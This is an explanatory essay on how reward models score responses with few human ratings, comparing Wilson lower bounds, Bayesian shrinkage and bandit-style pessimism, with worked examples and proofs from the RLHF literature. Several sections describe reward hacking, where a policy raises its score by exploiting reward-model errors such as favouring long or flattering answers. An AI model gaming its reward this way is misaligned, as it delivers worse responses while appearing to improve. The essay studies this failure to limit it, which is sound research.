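# Scoring AI responses that few people have rated: lower bounds, shrinkage and pessimism in reward models

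## How reward models learn from a handful of ratings

A reward model is trained on human ratings or comparisons to give any response a numerical score. Developers use reward models to train AI systems, mostly language models, because a system in training produces far more responses than people could read. People judge a small sample, the reward model extends their judgements to everything else, and training then pushes the AI system (called the policy) towards responses with high scores. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers need human judges less in mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check an answer directly, but they still need them elsewhere. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) give the example of an engaging story, which a person has to read and judge because no rule can verify its pace or plot.

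Many of the responses that a reward model scores have only a handful of ratings, one or none, and an average of so few is an unreliable guide to what raters in general would say. Statisticians have long dealt with sparse feedback, and three of their methods are relevant here. A developer can rank responses by a lower confidence bound, the low end of the range of values that are plausible given the ratings. Shrinkage moves each estimate toward an overall average, and moves it further when the estimate rests on fewer ratings. Pessimism, in offline bandit theory (the study of choosing well from a fixed record of past choices), means picking the policy that does best on the assumption that uncertain rewards are low. The effect of each method depends on how ratings are turned into a score and how training uses that score.

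### From comparisons to a score

Some raters give a thumbs-up or a mark out of five. More often a rater sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one, which, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, observe, is much easier than writing an ideal answer from scratch. The standard way to turn such choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every response has a hidden reward r, and that the chance of a rater picking A over B depends only on the gap between the two rewards:

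P(rater picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If two responses have the same score, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. The higher-scored response has a 73% chance if the gap is one point and an 88% chance if it is two. Adding ten to every score doesn't change these probabilities, so a reward of 4.2 is meaningful only relative to other scores.

Developers fit the model by maximum likelihood, which means finding the scores that make the raters' actual choices most probable. If four people compare A with B and three pick A, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1. If only one person compares them and picks A, the likelihood keeps rising as the gap widens, so no finite gap fits best.

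A reward model can learn from a single label per pair because it pools information across responses instead of fitting a separate score to each one. It is usually a language model whose last layer developers have replaced with one that outputs a single number. Responses with similar internal representations get similar scores, so a label on one pair shifts the scores of many other responses. This pooling works less well the further a response is from anything people have rated, and the score alone doesn't show whether it is well supported or an extrapolation.

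A dataset can also contain fewer independent labels than its size suggests. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how labellers for OpenAI's InstructGPT each ranked between four and nine responses to a prompt. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairwise comparisons, but they aren't independent because they all come from one person's ranking. When the team shuffled the comparisons from all prompts together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data, so they instead processed all the comparisons from each prompt as a unit.

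### What training does with the score

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged. It draws n responses from the policy, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score.

In reinforcement learning the policy does change, step by step, so that high-scoring responses become more probable. Left alone, this process tends to drift towards whatever the reward model happens to overrate. Developers therefore subtract a KL penalty, a charge for moving the policy's response probabilities away from those of a reference model, usually the policy as it stood before this stage of training. The quantity to maximise becomes

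average reward − τ × KL(policy, reference)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the logarithm of new probability divided by old. The best policy under this rule gives each response its old probability multiplied by e^(r/τ), then rescales so that everything sums to one. An extra τ of reward thus makes a response about 2.7 times as likely, relative to the others. Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty expressly to limit over-optimisation of the reward model. It is a blunt tool for thin evidence, though. The charge depends on how far the probabilities move, and is the same whether a thousand ratings stand behind a high score or none.

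Best-of-n also has a KL distance, equal to log n − (n−1)/n, which is about 2 for 20 draws and about 5.9 for 1,000. Researchers can therefore plot both methods on one axis, as a rough measure of how strongly each one optimizes.

### How many people rate one response

Reward models usually learn from responses that very few people have rated. About 40 contractors did the labelling for InstructGPT, and Ouyang and colleagues write that most comparisons had a single labeller because of cost. Public data sets have somewhat more raters. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), which concerns AI agents that leak private information, has two to six annotators per prompt in its training data, with a median of two. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) lists averages of 3.5 annotators per pair for HelpSteer2, 4 for MultiPref and 7.56 for a collection of Reddit summaries, which has only 3,217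 pairs. Even four annotators is unusual. For its training set, *ResponseRank* (2025) keeps one of MultiPref's four annotations at random "to simulate typical RLHF data collection".

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) puts the cost of a label at $0.10 to $0.70 per pair, for anything from ten seconds to five minutes of work. At those prices, a second opinion on 100,000 pairs costs $10,000 to $70,000, and the same money would buy 100,000 new pairs. *Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) proved a result for the related problem of comparing two classifiers with a fixed budget of noisy labels: one label on each of many examples works better than a majority vote on fewer. The intuition carries over to reward models fairly well. A repeat label reduces the rating error on one item, while a new item helps to average out rating errors across the whole set and widens the range of prompts and responses.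 Nathan Lambert's online book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* also describes a practical reason to label new items, which is that the preference data should come from the model in training. As that model changes, its old responses go out of date, and the next round of money is spent on fresh ones.

Labelling new items is not always better than relabelling old ones. In *Quantity vs Quality*, Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller (2022) added controlled amounts of label noise to a standard set of handwritten digits and found that relabelling old examples helped more as the noise increased. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports almost no improvement from adding 12 million uncurated pairs to a small seed set. The best choice also depends on what the labels are for. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues studied the trade-off between more items and more raters when the labels are used to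 test a model instead of training it. As Korn and Welty (2026) summarise the result in *Building better AI benchmarks*, more items help most when the aim is to match the majority vote, but capturing the range of opinion requires more raters, often more than ten per item instead of the usual one to five.

### Why the top score is often a lucky one

Suppose a developer has twenty responses to a prompt, and 60% of people would approve of each. Three raters give each response a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. The chance that all three approve of a given response is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 21.6%. The chance that this happens to none of the twenty is 0.784 to the twentieth power, which is under 1%. So there is about a 99% chance that at least one response gets three approvals, and on average about four do. The top-rated response will therefore almost always have a 100% approval rate among its raters, even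 though its true rate is 60%, the same as the others.

The error comes from picking the maximum, even though no rater made a mistake and nobody biased the sample. The highest of many noisy scores is likely to be one that noise pushed upwards, and this can easily hide a real difference. If one of the twenty responses is truly better, with 80% approval, it gets a perfect record about half the time and then ties for first place with about four others that were lucky. If the developer breaks ties at random, the better response wins about 12% of the time, compared with 5% if the developer picks from all twenty at random.

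With ten ratings per response instead of three, the chance that at least one of twenty average responses gets a perfect record by luck falls to about 11%. But the developer has to pay for 200 ratings instead of 60, and in roughly three cases out of five, some average response still gets nine or ten approvals. The problem is worse when some responses have fewer ratings than others. A response that 60% of raters would approve has a 60% chance of a perfect average with one rating, but a 0.6% chance with ten. Ranking by plain averages therefore tends to put the responses with the fewest ratings at the top.

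### Reward hacking as selection at scale

Training repeats this selection of the highest score, but over far more than twenty candidates and with a reward model in place of the three raters. The reward model's errors are also worse than bad luck in one respect: the model pools information across responses, so an error usually affects many of them. If longer answers happened to win most of the comparisons in the data, the model may overrate long answers in general, and the policy can then raise its score on any prompt by writing more. Reward hacking means raising the score by exploiting the reward model's errors, without making responses better.

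Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, gave the classic measurement. Human labels in the necessary numbers would have cost too much, so they let a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for people. They used its verdicts on pairs of responses to train proxy reward models, most of them far smaller, and then optimised against the proxies while keeping an eye on the gold score. At first both scores went up. Then the gold score peaked and fell while the proxy score went on climbing. For best-of-n, with d for the square root of the KL distance, the gold score followed

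gold reward = d(α − βd)

which reaches its top at d = α/2β. The coefficients α and β depend on the size of the proxy and on the amount of data. The team settled on this formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and then tested it on n up to 60,000. Proxies with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did hardly better than chance; beyond that, more comparisons meant higher gold scores and less over-optimisation. A KL penalty did not raise the gold score attainable at a given distance. It acted like stopping early on the same curve, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

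Is this just the twenty-response example on a larger scale? Partly. Gao and colleagues work out the case in which the proxy score is the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise. The true reward to expect from a response is then

average + (score − average) × V / (V + N)

with V for the variance of true rewards and N for the variance of the noise (which here averages zero). In the example V is zero, so a higher score promises nothing. When V is positive, a higher score always promises a higher true reward, only less than it appears to. Noise of this simple kind can explain disappointment, but it can't explain a decline. For the decline Gao and colleagues mainly blame the other sort of error, in which the policy moves into territory where the proxy has no data and its old correlations break down. Their own example is length: an answer can go on getting longer after length has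 stopped being a virtue.

Four years later Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the number of comparisons to the formula. In their model, responses have independent, normally distributed rewards, and the policy is optimised using M comparisons and a KL budget of K. Its gain over the reference grows roughly as the square root of K or of log M, whichever is smaller, so the data do not support optimisation beyond a K of about log M. In their experiments, which used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and best-of-n up to 8,192, the gain also grew slowly with more data. A 500-fold increase in comparisons, from 600 to 300,000, raises the square root of log M only from 2.5 to 3.6. The exact curve is less certain, since a plain logarithm fits almost equally well for the smallest proxy. Aouad and colleagues compare reward optimisation to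 picking the best of a series of random draws using noisy feedback, which is close to the position of the developer with the twenty responses.

### Doubt about the average, and disagreement between people

Both sets of experiments use one gold model in place of all the human raters. Its labels may be noisy (in some runs Aouad and colleagues drew them at random, which changed about a third of them), but they are all based on a single true reward, whereas human raters may not share one.

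Ratings can be uncertain for two reasons. Estimation uncertainty is doubt about what raters think on average, and it falls as more of them answer. If 60% of people approve of a response, the standard error of the average is about 28 percentage points with three raters and about 5 with a hundred. Rater disagreement is the split between the 60% who approve and the 40% who don't, and collecting more ratings does not reduce it.

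A single rating per response cannot separate differences between responses from differences between raters. For example, in one pool of responses, everyone might approve of 60% and no one of the rest, while in another, every response might have the approval of 60% of people. With one rating per response, both pools produce the same data: 60% thumbs-up and 40% thumbs-down. Adding a second rater distinguishes the pools, because two raters always agree on the first and agree only 52% of the time on the second. Some of that disagreement may be carelessness, which can be checked only by asking the same person again.

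The Bradley–Terry model also doesn't distinguish between people disagreeing with each other and each person being unsure. The gap in reward is the same 0.4 whether 60% of people firmly prefer A or every person has a 60% chance of choosing A. Average agreement rates don't help much. Ouyang and colleagues found that their labellers agreed about 73% of the time, and Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found about 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers. Agreement of 73% could mean that every pair of responses split people 84 to 16, or that people were unanimous on 46% of pairs and split evenly on the rest.

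Which of the two a developer should care about depends on the raters' role. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) says annotators may extend the designers' own judgement to new cases, supply evidence about some fact, or have authority as representatives of the public. In the first role, disagreement is mostly noise, and averaging it away does no harm. But if the fact in question is what a community thinks, the spread of opinion is part of the answer. Developers of data sets often decide how to treat disagreement without much discussion. For HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues collected three to five annotations per pair and kept the three that agreed most. If even those three lay far apart, they discarded the pair because they considered the task too subjective or thought annotators had missed something. This surely removes some careless work, but it would remove the ratings of a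 consistent minority just as effectively.

A rule for scoring responses with few ratings has to be judged on more than accuracy. One criterion is whether it limits reward hacking by keeping lucky and unsupported scores from winning. Another is whether it lets new responses be found, since a response better than any so far starts with no ratings. A third is how it affects minority raters, whose dissent can be indistinguishable from noise in a small sample.

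## Three rules for scoring thinly rated responses

Suppose three people rate response A and all of them approve, while 100 people rate response B and 80 of them approve. A has the higher raw average, 1.00 to 0.80. But ordinary responses often get three approvals out of three, as the example of the twenty responses showed, and a response that 80 out of 100 people approve of is very unlikely to be bad. Lower bounds, shrinkage and pessimism all adjust an average for the number of ratings behind it, but they don't all rank B above A.

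### The Wilson lower bound

The best-known case for ranking by a lower bound comes from web design. Evan Miller's *How Not To Sort By Average Rating* (2009) shows programmers who want to list the best-rated items first why two scores fail. Subtracting negative ratings from positive ones favours items with many ratings. An item with 5,500 positive and 4,500 negative ratings ranks above one with 600 and 400, although only 55% of its raters liked it, against 60% for the other. The plain average can rank items with few ratings too high. It puts an item with two positive ratings above one with 100 positive and one negative. Miller recommended sorting by the lower end of a confidence interval that Edwin B. Wilson published in 1927. Miller reports that Reddit, Yelp and Digg later adopted this method.

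Wilson's interval contains every approval rate that is compatible with the ratings. A rate p counts as compatible if the share of raters who approved, s, lies within z standard errors of p. With n ratings the standard error is √(p(1−p)/n), and for a 95% interval z is 1.96. The lowest compatible rate is then

lower bound = [s + z²/2n − z√(s(1−s)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

When every rater approves, this reduces to n/(n + z²), so A scores 3/6.84, or 0.44. B scores 0.71 and ranks first. A response with a perfect record needs ten ratings to overtake B, but that number depends on the choice of z. According to EFAVDB's *Ranking revisited*, a blog post about Miller's rule, Reddit sets z to 1.281, and five perfect ratings are then enough.

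The Wilson formula relies on a bell-curve approximation, which is poor for very small samples. If 44% of people would approve of A, all three raters would approve about 8% of the time, but at the lower end of a 95% interval that chance should be only 2.5%. An exact calculation lowers A's bound from 0.44 to 0.29. So the Wilson bound is less cautious than a 95% interval should be when ratings are fewest.

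It is also very harsh on items with only negative votes. EFAVDB points out that an item scores exactly zero if its first votes are all negative, so a competitor could send a newly opened restaurant to the bottom of a list with a quick down-vote. An item rejected by its only rater scores the same as one rejected by all 100 of its raters. Miller's code also gives unrated items zero.

### Shrinkage toward a prior

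Shrinkage starts from an expectation about responses in general, called the prior. For approval rates the convenient choice is a beta distribution, written Beta(a, b), which has the effect of adding a imaginary approvals and b imaginary disapprovals to every record. If k of n real raters approve, the estimate is

(a + k) / (a + b + n)

This is the posterior mean, the average of all possible approval rates, weighted by how probable each one is given the prior and the ratings. The method also works for ratings with more than two levels. For books rated from zero to five stars, *Bayesian Ranking for Rated Items* (2017) uses six starting counts, which describe the votes a typical new book would get.

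A Beta(6, 4) prior adds ten imaginary ratings with 60% approval. It gives A a score of 9/13, or 0.69, and B a score of 86/110, or 0.78, so B ranks first. A Beta(8, 2) prior also adds ten imaginary ratings, but with 80% approval. A then gets 0.85 and B gets 0.80, so A ranks first even though the real ratings are the same. With ten imaginary ratings, A ranks first when their average approval is above about 73%.

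The strength of the prior also matters. If the prior average stays at 60% but counts for only two imaginary ratings, A leads 0.84 to 0.80. A weak prior describes a pool in which some responses please nearly everyone and others almost no one, so three approvals are fairly good evidence of an excellent response. In a pool where nearly all responses are close to 60%, the same three approvals are probably luck.

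Shrinkage also works for scores that aren't approval rates. In general,

estimate = prior average + w × (observed average − prior average)

w = V / (V + S)

where V is the variance of true quality between responses and S is the sampling variance of the observed average, which falls as ratings come in. Gao and colleagues' correction for independent noise in a reward model has the same form. Henderson and Newton (2013), in *Making the cut*, write it for a prior average of zero and a V of one, which turns the estimate into the observed value divided by S + 1. For beta priors the weight works out as n/(n + a + b). Under Beta(6, 4), A's own ratings get a weight of 0.23 and B's get 0.91. (The same formula can correct for a harsh or generous rater who has marked only a few responses.)

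A developer can guess the prior or estimate it from all the ratings, an approach called empirical Bayes. *How Not to Sort by a Complicated Frequentist Formula*, a reply to Miller on the forum LessWrong, suggests using the share of positive votes among all votes on a site as the prior average and fitting the prior's strength by maximum likelihood. This shortcut for the average is a little risky because heavily rated items dominate the total. If good items attract the most votes, the prior will be too high for everything else.

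### Subtracting a confidence width

In bandit theory, a learner chooses among options with unknown average rewards, like a gambler facing a row of slot machines. In the offline version, the learner has only a record of past plays, and raw averages are unreliable for options with few plays, just as they are for responses with few ratings. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021) gives the example of a poor option that paid out on its only play, so its average looks perfect.

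The pessimistic rule subtracts a width that shrinks as the count grows:

score = average − √(log(2K/δ) / 2n)

for K options with rewards between 0 and 1. The small number δ is the accepted chance that any of the intervals misses its true value. With two options and a δ of 5%, the width is 0.85 for A and 0.15 for B, so A scores 0.15 and B 0.65. These widths are larger than Wilson's because they hold for samples of any size, without a bell-curve approximation, and because they cover both options at once. They also ignore the observed average, so one rejection out of one no longer scores the same as 100 out of 100. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* gives options with no data an average of 0 and a width of 1.

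Another pessimistic method is to compare worst cases. The developer lists all reward functions that are plausible given the ratings, finds each option's lowest score under any of them, and chooses the option whose lowest score is highest. With Wilson's intervals, A's approval rate could be anywhere from 0.44 to 1.00 and B's from 0.71 to 0.87. The developer chooses B because its lowest possible rate is higher. When the options are single responses, this method is the same as ranking by the lower bound.

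Adding the width instead of subtracting it gives an optimistic upper bound. On Wilson's intervals, A then leads by 1.00 to 0.87. *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2021) puts all these rules into one formula, average + α/√n, where a negative α gives a lower bound, zero gives the raw average and a positive α gives an upper bound. Optimism makes most sense when the learner can keep trying options, because a wrong guess leads to new data that correct it. Without new data, optimism can still do better than pessimism, but less often. Xiao and colleagues explain that when the record covers all the bad options thoroughly and neglects the good ones, an upper bound leads to a good option and a lower bound leads to a bad one. The results are reversed when the record covers a good option and neglects the bad ones.

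The table shows how A and B fare under each rule, with a few changes of setting.

| Rule | A (3 of 3) | B (80 of 100) | First |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw average | 1.00 | 0.80 | A |
| Wilson lower bound, z = 1.96 | 0.44 | 0.71 | B |
| Wilson lower bound, z = 1.281 | 0.65 | 0.74 | B |
| Wilson lower bound, z = 0.8 | 0.82 | 0.77 | A |
| Posterior mean, Beta(6, 4) | 0.69 | 0.78 | B |
| Posterior mean, Beta(8, 2) | 0.85 | 0.80 | A |
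| Posterior mean, Beta(1.2, 0.8) | 0.84 | 0.80 | A |
| Bandit lower bound, δ = 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.65 | B |
| Wilson upper bound, z = 1.96 | 1.00 | 0.87 | A |

A lower bound always penalises a response for having few ratings, though a small z can make the penalty too small to change the order. Shrinkage pulls a thinly rated response's score toward the prior average, which can raise or lower it, so shrinkage is cautious only when the prior average is low. If one of a response's three raters approves of it, a Beta(8, 2) prior raises its score from 0.33 to 0.69, while the Wilson bound lowers it to 0.06.

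If every response has the same number of ratings and the same prior, none of these rules changes the order. The scores of the twenty responses with three ratings each would all change, but the lucky ones would stay on top. The corrected scores can still help a developer decide whether to use the top response or a well-tested fallback. But when each response in a data set has only one rating, counting ratings can't separate lucky responses from good ones.

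### The argument over expected value

*How Not to Sort by a Complicated Frequentist Formula* objects to using a lower bound at all. The bound treats every item as "guilty until proven innocent", which the post considers necessary only because Miller's model has no estimate of what a typical item is like. With such an estimate, unproven items default to the average and the posterior mean is the natural score. Suppose one item has five positive votes and no negative ones, and another has 40 positive and 10 negative. Miller's formula ranks them the same way on every site, but the post argues that the ranking should depend on the site. If most items there have 100% approval, the first item is probably one of them and the second is worse than usual. If most items are poor, the first item's perfect record is more likely to be luck. One commenter replied that badly chosen priors could make the method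 far worse than Wilson's, and asked for a comparison on test data before anyone adopted it.

Coey and Hung (2022), in *Empirical Bayes Selection for Value Maximization*, give formal support for the expected-value view. They show that when picking a fixed number of items from a noisy list, choosing those with the highest posterior means maximizes the expected total value. Having to estimate the prior lowers that total only slightly, because an imperfect prior mostly causes mistakes near the cut-off, where the items are almost equally good. They confirmed this in simulations based on 4,677 internet experiments, where the task was to pick the best tenth.

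Posterior means also correct for lucky top scores. If the prior is right, the response with the highest posterior mean is, on average, as good as its score. Shrinkage has already removed the expected luck, so a further deduction for uncertainty would correct for it twice. Deducting more makes sense only if overrating does more harm than underrating or if the prior may be wrong.

Miller gives the first of these reasons in *Bayesian Average Ratings* (2012). He calls his earlier rule a "hack" that happened to match people's sense that items at the top of a list should be unlikely to be bad. In the new version, each item starts from a prior, and the site's owner chooses L, how many times worse it is to rank an item too high than too low. The score that minimises the expected loss is the point with a fraction 1/(1 + L) of the posterior probability below it. Miller suggests an L of five, so the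 true approval rate has a one-in-six chance of being below the score. With a prior that treats all approval rates as equally likely, A then scores 0.64 and B 0.76. If both errors are equally bad, A leads by 0.84 to 0.80, but B leads again when L is two. Any pessimism comes from the loss function rather than from invented down-votes in the prior. Miller's method therefore treats what responses are usually like separately from how much a mistake matters, whereas the Wilson bound combines the two.

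The best ranking can depend on the developer's goal, even without any special fear of mistakes. A developer may want to find exceptional responses rather than those with the highest average. Beta(6, 4) ranks B first, but under it the chance that more than 90% of people would approve is about 2.6% for A and less than 0.1% for B, so this goal favours A. *Invidious Comparisons* (2020) makes the general point that different loss functions can select different items when some are measured more noisily than others. Henderson and Newton show that raw averages fill a top list with noisily measured items, while posterior means give too many places to well-measured ones. Their alternative maximises the expected overlap between the reported list and the true one. *Prior Distributions for Ranking Problems* (2016) objects to goals based purely on rank, because they treat swapping two nearly equal items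 as no better than swapping two very different ones. That objection seems right for a reward model, because what matters is how good the chosen responses are.

Another commenter on LessWrong thought that a sorting rule should above all account for the value of information, because otherwise new posts "drop into the void". Beta(6, 4) gives A about a one-in-four chance of a true approval rate above 0.78, which is B's score. Showing A to twenty more people would take little effort and might reveal a better response for later readers, but a rule that ranks A low may prevent this. Single Lunch's *A decade later, Reddit's comment sorting still fails to do its job* (2019) calculates that under Reddit's version of the Wilson rule, a comment with 85% approval needs about 25 votes before its score comes close to that figure, and a comment far down the page may never get them. However, when a developer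 trains a policy on a fixed set of ratings, choosing an uncertain response doesn't produce any new ratings to learn from.

A lower bound can penalise disagreement among raters as well as a scarcity of ratings, though neither side of this argument discusses disagreement much. Miller (2014), in *Ranking Items With Star Ratings*, adds one imaginary rating at each of five star levels, takes the average, and subtracts a multiple of its uncertainty. Suppose one item gets three stars from each of ten people, while another gets five stars from five people and one star from five others. Both average three stars, but with a 90% interval the first scores 2.66 and the second 2.25, because split opinions make the average less certain. A response that divides raters can therefore rank below one with the same average that they all consider middling. The gap narrows as ratings accumulate, but it can decide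 the order when there are only a few.

### Responses that nobody has rated

During training, a policy mostly produces responses that no one has seen, so n is zero for nearly all of them. The three rules can't guide training on these unrated responses because each rule would give them all the same score. Miller's 2009 code would give them zero, a beta prior would give them the prior average, and the bandit rule would give them the minimum.

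A reward model avoids the problem by predicting a response's score from its features. In shrinkage, this prediction acts as a prior that differs from response to response. Miller's Bayesian version already allowed for this on a small scale, for example by starting items with a photo at three up-votes. *Targeted Parameter Estimation for Robust Empirical Bayes Ranking* (2025) describes shrinking noisy estimates toward either a common mean or a regression surface, which is a prediction from known features. But when a response has no ratings, the weight on its own record is zero, so the estimate is the prediction. If the reward model overrates long answers, shrinking toward its predictions doesn't correct that.

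This is also where the expected-value argument is weakest. Coey and Hung assume that an item's true value is unrelated to how noisily it was measured. That may be roughly true of internet experiments, but it is unlikely to hold for a policy in training, which tends to find responses that the reward model overrates where data are scarce. An average over the rated responses may be much too high for the ones the policy finds.

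Pessimism needs a width for each new response. For a simple kind of reward model, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, show how to calculate one. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, such as the outputs of a language model's last hidden layer, and that people's comparisons serve to estimate the weights. The width for a response with features x is proportional to

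√((x − v)ᵀ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (x − v))

where the matrix Σ summarises how the responses in the compared pairs differed from each other, v is a reference point, and λ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. Suppose that the only features are length and humour. In 100 comparisons the two responses differ by one unit of length, and in one comparison they differ by one unit of humour. If λ is negligible, a response that departs from the reference by one unit of humour has a width ten times that of a response that departs by one unit of length. The counts have come back, but they now belong to features instead of responses.

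The method needs the reference point v because comparisons reveal only differences between responses. If all responses share a feature, comparisons can't show what that feature is worth. Without v, uncertainty about its worth could make every width enormous, even though it doesn't affect which response is chosen. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature values in the data as v. They also take the worst case over a whole policy instead of one response at a time. The same plausible reward function must then apply to all of the policy's responses, so the penalty is never larger than the average of the separate penalties, and is often smaller. Their guarantees depend on coverage, meaning how well the rated responses represent those that a good policy would give.

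In a real reward model the features usually change during training, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm may not work directly with a neural network. They point to approximations from offline reinforcement learning. They see the KL penalty as another way to introduce pessimism, although its size doesn't depend on how many ratings support a response.

Another substitute is an ensemble of several reward models trained for the same task. Their average score replaces the average rating, and their disagreement replaces the width. A developer can subtract a multiple of the disagreement to be pessimistic, or add it to find responses worth showing to raters. But all the models may learn the same error from their shared training data, such as overrating long answers. Their scores will then be similar and the estimated uncertainty too low, which can't happen when the uncertainty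 is based on a count of zero ratings.

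## What proofs show about acting on scarce ratings

A pessimistic policy can pass over good responses because few people have rated similar ones. Proofs can show what a developer gains in exchange. They cover every data set that meets their assumptions, including unlucky ones that an experiment might never produce. Zhu and colleagues give the central proof for reward models, using the width based on feature counts to show when a pessimistic policy succeeds and a plain one fails.

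### Why a lower bound limits the loss

Zhu and colleagues write a response's true reward as θ·x, where x lists its d features and θ their unknown weights. The developer first estimates the weights from n Bradley–Terry comparisons by maximum likelihood. With probability at least 1 − δ, and leaving out a small stabilising term, the error of this estimate is at most

C √((d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n))

Here C is an unspecified constant. γ shrinks exponentially as the range of possible rewards widens, because people nearly always choose the better of two very unequal responses, so their choices reveal little about the exact size of the gap. The formula gives more weight to errors on features where the compared responses often differed, so an estimate can satisfy the bound and still be badly wrong about a feature that hardly varied.

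The weights within this distance of the estimate form a confidence set, which contains the true weights with probability 1 − δ. The developer then chooses the policy with the best worst case in this set.

The argument that this works is short enough to give in full, and Xiao and colleagues think it was folklore before anyone published it. Suppose the true weights are in the set. The chosen response is then at least as good as its lower bound. Its lower bound is at least as high as the best response's lower bound, or the developer would have chosen the best response instead. And the best response's lower bound is at most two widths below its true reward. So

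loss ≤ 2 × (width of the best response)

The result no longer depends on the widths of the other responses, so it doesn't matter how uncertain the developer is about the bad responses, or how many there are, provided the good one is well understood.

Plain estimates have no such protection. *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare, 2020) proves a general bound on the loss from maximising any imperfect score. One part of the bound is small if there is at least one good option that the score doesn't badly underrate. The other part is the largest overestimate of any option, so it is small only if the score doesn't badly overrate any of them, which is a much harder condition to meet. Pessimism trades overestimates for underestimates, which do less damage.

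### One misleading comparison

To show that plain maximum likelihood can really fail, Zhu and colleagues construct an example with four responses. Their features are abstract, but the example is easier to follow if one feature is flattery, with a true weight of −1, and the other is a worked example, with a true weight of 0.1. (A third feature appears in none of the responses.)

| Response | Flattery | Worked example | True reward |
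|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | −0.9 |
| 2 | yes | no | −1.0 |
| 3 | no | no | 0 |
| 4 | no | yes | 0.1 |

Raters compare responses 1 and 2 n − 1 times, which shows how much a worked example affects the reward. They compare responses 2 and 3 only once, and that comparison is the only evidence about flattery. Response 3 is better by one point, but under the Bradley–Terry model the rater still has a 27% chance of picking response 2. If that happens, maximum likelihood gives flattery a large positive weight. The greedy policy, which picks the response with the highest estimated reward, then chooses a flattering response whose true reward is at least one point below that of response 4.

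Collecting more data in the same way doesn't help, because all the new comparisons concern worked examples. The expected loss stays at about 0.27 however large n becomes. (Zhu and colleagues state the bound as 0.1, which leaves room for bad luck in the other comparisons.)

Suppose the pessimistic policy uses response 3 as its reference point, so response 3 scores exactly zero. If the confidence set contains the true weights, the lower bounds of responses 1 and 2 can't be higher than their true rewards of −0.9 and −1, so the policy never chooses flattery. At first it may choose response 3, whose true reward is 0.1 lower than that of response 4. As comparisons accumulate, the width for response 4 shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Its lower bound eventually rises above zero, and the policy switches to it.

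No rater has compared response 4 with another response. The policy can still choose it safely because it differs from the reference only in having a worked example, and raters have judged worked examples many times.

### When good responses are hardly rated

For the pessimistic policy, the full bound multiplies the estimation error by a measure of coverage:

loss ≤ constant × √((d + log(1/δ)) / n) × √((x* − v)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x* − v))

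The last factor, the coverage term, is the earlier width formula applied to x*, the average feature list of the best policy's responses. In the flattery example it is about 1. If raters had instead compared flattery n − 1 times and worked examples once, it would be about √n, which cancels the 1/√n in front, so the bound would not shrink as n grew. A pessimistic policy would never include worked examples, however much people liked them, because one favourable comparison can't rule out that they do harm.

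The main weakness of the guarantee is that it does not extend to a much better response of an unfamiliar kind. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, points out that a pessimistic policy avoids poorly covered regions even when their true value may be high. But Zhu and colleagues show that their bound holds against any comparison policy, not only the best one, so a developer can expect to do nearly as well as the best policy that the ratings cover well.

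Zhu and colleagues prove that, within the same coverage limits, every method loses an amount of order √(d/n) times the coverage limit on the hardest problems. Pessimism's loss is within a constant factor of this, so no other method does much better.

*Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) uses a simpler measure of coverage: the average over prompts of one divided by the probability that the reference policy gives the best response. If that probability is one in 1,000 for every prompt, the coefficient is 1,000. For ordinary text the coefficient would be enormous, because the probability of any exact 200-word answer is tiny. A useful guarantee for long responses therefore has to rely on features that many responses share, which means it depends on the reward model having the right features. The paper also notes that its pessimistic rule is hard to use in practice because it needs the coverage of every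 candidate policy.

### Why optimism can be just as good in the worst case

Xiao and colleagues seem to contradict all this by concluding that optimistic, neutral and pessimistic rules are all minimax optimal, meaning that their worst cases are about as good as possible. They study a fixed record of direct ratings for k options and the family of rules that add α/√n to each average. A rule's worst case is its largest expected loss over all possible true averages, given the number of ratings for each option. They prove that no rule can bring this worst case below a constant times 1/√m, where m is the number of ratings for the least-rated option, and that every rule in the family comes within a logarithmic factor of that limit as long as α isn't too large in either direction.

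The two results are compatible because the worst case depends on the least-rated option. The flattery example shows this, although the settings differ slightly because Xiao and colleagues use ratings instead of comparisons. The example has only one comparison about flattery, whatever n is. With so little evidence, every rule has a bad worst case, and Zhu and colleagues' example happens to be the bad case for greedy and optimistic rules.

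The bad case for pessimism has the same comparisons but different raters. Suppose people like flattery, so that its weight is +1 and response 1 is the best, with a reward of 1.1. The greedy policy finds it unless the single rater goes against the general taste, which again happens 27% of the time. The pessimistic policy never finds it. For large n, and ignoring the small chance that a confidence set misses the truth, the expected losses are:

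| Policy | Raters dislike flattery | Raters like flattery |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Pessimistic | 0 | 1 |
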